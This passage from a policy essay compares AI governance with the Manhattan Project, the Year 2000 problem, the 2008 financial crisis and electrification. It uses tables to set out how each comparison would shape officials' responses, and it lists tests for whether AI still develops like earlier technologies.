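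Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show what would fail and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is partly right. Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project is a good example because it is about how people behave, not physics. Soviet spies obtained secrets even from Los Alamos, one of the most closely guarded places in the world. Ord therefore rejects plans to leave AI safety research until just before someone builds powerful AI, since rivals would be too close behind to leave time for it.

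Other lessons depend less on nuclear history. For example, it is from studying software that researchers conclude an inspection agency would struggle with it. A precedent can also make bad proposals respectable, as well as ambitious ones.

Researchers who compare AI with nuclear power stations instead of bombs reach less dramatic conclusions. Power station operators have to show regulators that certain risks are below a set limit. Akash Wasil, who suggested a White House office for AI emergencies, and his colleagues want AI developers to do the same. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, under which a government has to show that a product is dangerous before restricting it.

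### The Year 2000 problem

Unlike the atomic bomb, which surprised nearly everyone, the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, had a date known in advance. Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers stored only the last two digits of a year. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, gives the example of someone born in 1950. In 1999 a program would subtract 50 from 99 and get the right age, but a year later it would subtract 50 from 00 and get minus 50. Some programs would keep running despite the error, while others would save false records or stop working. Robert Bemer, a computer scientist, published a warning in 1971, but wide concern began only a few years before the deadline.

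*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending on Y2K repairs at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates range from about $300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to $500 billion. When 2000 arrived, little went wrong. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system had trouble.

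People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster. Quiggin, an economist who sat on the board of an Australian government organisation at the time, sides with the sceptics in *Y2K*. He points out that schools, small businesses and whole countries that did little to prepare also had few problems. He thinks critical systems needed repair, but that it would have been better to fix faults in most others as they appeared.

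The Conversation replies that software patches went out worldwide and protected people who had not prepared. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, surprised by how well other countries had done, offered further explanations. It said that some countries had made rapid repairs in the last two months of 1999, using tools and experience from countries that had started earlier, and that others had switched to manual operation or set their computers' clocks back. The senators judged the spending justified, but they had spent two years pressing for action. Quiggin, too, had taken a public position beforehand, predicting that little would happen. He says there was almost no peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits.

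Both sides are probably right about different machines. A software engineer commented under Quiggin's post that checks had found faults that would have affected a laboratory company serving millions of patients, but the advice to Quiggin's organisation included checking even the microwave ovens. People also greatly overestimated how many chips embedded in equipment would fail. The forecast was 2% to 3% in late 1998 and early 1999, but tests had reduced it to 0.001% by the last quarter of 1999. More testing at the start might have saved a lot of money.

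Y2K is hard to learn from because little would have happened whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. In 1976 people could at least see that swine flu had not spread.

By the spring of 2026, AI models were finding serious flaws in widely used software almost daily. *Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026) compares this to the rush to update every system before 2000, except that nobody knows which systems are vulnerable or when the deadline is. Not having a date is a serious disadvantage, because a shared deadline makes work much easier to organise. About 120 countries sent delegates to the United Nations' first Y2K meeting in December 1998. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, thought that "probably half" of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries took part in the second meeting six months later, and by then nearly all had begun serious repairs.

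The repairs to how programs handled dates also lasted, whereas a stronger AI model may find flaws that the previous one missed.

Loeb draws a different lesson. Two-digit years became a standard because they saved money, and thirty years later even people who never used a computer depended on systems that contained them. He suggests watching where organisations are now trying to save money by building AI into banking, telecommunications and energy.

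### The financial crisis of 2008

The 2008 financial crisis shows how dangerous dependence can be when nobody can see all of it. Banks had bundled American home loans into securities and sold them around the world. Investors relied on rating agencies, which gave many of the securities their highest grade. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on tens of billions of dollars' worth of them. Many firms believed they had passed their risk to others, but much of it had ended up with a few companies that could not bear it.

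Some people had warned of the danger. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told central bankers that new financial products might be making the system riskier. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called his basic premise misguided. Competition also kept worried bankers from stopping. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, said that as long as the music was playing, his bank had to keep dancing. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally.

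Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008. The next day, a fund that savers had considered almost as safe as cash announced losses on Lehman's debt, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue on 3 October, 18 days after the failure. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened the rules for banks, did not become law until July 2010, and regulators then spent years working out the details.

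The rescue is evidence that governments can act within days once a danger is obvious. But central banks already had a remedy, which was lending almost unlimited money to firms that had run out of it. No institution could restore a failed power grid or recall a model's weights as easily.

The regulation that followed may be a better guide for AI. Regulators now run regular stress tests to calculate whether large banks would survive an imagined crash. Hatz lists finance among the industries that researchers study for ideas about regulating AI. A stress test for AI could identify which hospitals, banks and government departments would stop working if one model or supplier failed. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) names homogenisation as a risk of AI. If thousands of organisations use the same model, a single fault can affect them all at once, even if each has checked its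 own work carefully.

Dash observes that programmers already reuse shared code, assuming that someone else has probably checked it, much as investors relied on the rating agencies.

### Electricity and the industrial revolution

People who compare AI to electricity expect the changes to take decades, as they did in factories. Many homes waited even longer for power. In the mid-1930s, half a century after the first American power stations opened, about nine in ten American farms still had no mains electricity. Many got it only after the government began lending money for rural power lines.

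Makrehchi compares AI to the industrial revolution because both change work throughout the economy. He expects AI to take over particular tasks more often than whole jobs, and thinks people may lose their livelihoods before most of the benefits arrive. To address this, he recommends policies including retraining, wage insurance and stronger competition law.

Those benefits can take decades to arrive, which was too long for the British weavers who lost their trade to machines. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Regulation was also slow, and Parliament did not create a professional factory inspectorate until 1833, 62 years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill.

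Makrehchi also argues that history contains no true singularity, a break so complete that existing institutions cannot cope with it. His examples of shocks that societies absorbed include the Black Death and the Columbian exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. The Columbian exchange is a poor example because it looks manageable only from the point of view of the societies that survived it. Disease and conquest killed most of the people of the Americas and destroyed the Aztec and Inca states.

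### The shocks side by side

The table compares these events with the pandemic and with AI. Some of the entries for AI are judgements about the future.

| | Speed | Visible beforehand? | Origin | Who profits | Who can stop it | Does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Weeks | Yes, for about ten weeks | Natural, or possibly a laboratory accident | Few people | Nearly everyone, by keeping apart | The emergency did, but the virus remains |
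| Nuclear weapons | Years of secret work, then one day | To a few scientists | Deliberate | States that want power | A few governments | No |
| Year 2000 problem | A fixed date | Yes, for 29 years | A deliberate shortcut | Firms paid to repair it | Whoever runs the software | Yes, after repairs |
| Crisis of 2008 | Years of build-up, weeks of panic | To a few economists | A by-product of lending | Lenders, until they fail | Regulators beforehand, central banks afterwards | Yes, after several years |
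| Electricity and industry | Decades | Yes | Deliberate | Owners first, most people later | Hardly anyone once it has spread | No |
| Advanced AI | Months for abilities, years for adoption | Partly | Deliberate, with some unintended behaviour | Developers, investors and users | For now, a few companies and governments | Probably not |

Nuclear weapons resemble AI in more of these columns than the pandemic does, but a policy may depend on only one column. Profit explains much of the politics. Nobody wanted to keep the Y2K bug, so repairing it met little organised opposition, unlike restricting AI.

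### How a comparison can decide a policy

People who compare AI to the pandemic tend to worry about delay, so they favour acting quickly. Those who compare it to nuclear weapons look for materials to control, and those who compare it to electricity are inclined to be patient. Each group may then settle on a policy before looking closely at AI itself.

If a company discovered that its unreleased model could break into most of the world's software, officials might react differently depending on which past shock they compared it to.

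| Comparison | What officials would probably do | What they might overlook |
|---|---|---|
| The pandemic | Restrict use of the model within days | Defenders could use it to find flaws |
| Nuclear weapons | Guard the weights and track advanced chips | Rivals may soon build a similar model |
| Year 2000 problem | Repair essential software by an agreed date | Attackers will not wait for the date |
| Crisis of 2008 | Find out which services share the same software and arrange backups | Attackers can also use small systems that nobody listed |
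| Electricity | Let organisations adapt at their own pace | Criminals may adapt faster |

Some of these measures conflict, because repairing software quickly requires giving many people access to the model, while guarding the model requires limiting access to a few. Anthropic faced a similar choice in the spring of 2026. It let companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple test its new tools before a wider release, so that they could look for flaws in their own products while few others had access. Dash thought this was relatively careful, but he feared that other developers would be more reckless and would choose whom to protect according to their own interests. He wanted public officials without a profit motive to make such decisions. None of the five comparisons helps much in deciding who should make them.

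### Using several comparisons together

Makrehchi recommends using the nuclear, industrial and computing comparisons together because they cover different parts of AI. Familiar tools like standards, audits and liability can govern ordinary uses, such as customer service. He wants thresholds for AI abilities, independent audits and international coordination for the most dangerous uses. This seems sensible, since "AI" includes both a program that drafts letters and an agent that breaks into computers. Hatz finds the same approach in several proposals for new institutions, which combine functions from different international bodies instead of copying one.

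A person with several comparisons available can pick whichever one supports the conclusion they already hold. A company could compare AI to the Manhattan Project when it wants government money, and to electricity when the government proposes rules. A campaigner could switch from the pandemic to Hiroshima when the pandemic stops alarming people. Each comparison might be reasonable on its own, but none would change the person's conclusions.

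One safeguard is to say in advance what evidence would make a comparison stop fitting. Makrehchi offers five tests for whether AI is still developing like earlier technologies:

- Simple trends still predict how well models will perform.
- AI systems do not substantially improve their own training without human oversight.
- Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm.
- Shortages of chips, energy or data still limit progress.
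- Workers, schools and courts can adapt within years, without being overwhelmed in months.

In late 2026, most firms were still adopting AI slowly, and METR's trend still held as far as METR could measure it, but METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The comparison with electricity therefore fits most offices better than it fits Anthropic's laboratories. A government could reasonably be patient about office work while moving quickly on the security of frontier models. But Makrehchi gives no numbers for his tests, so people could still argue about whether AI had failed one.
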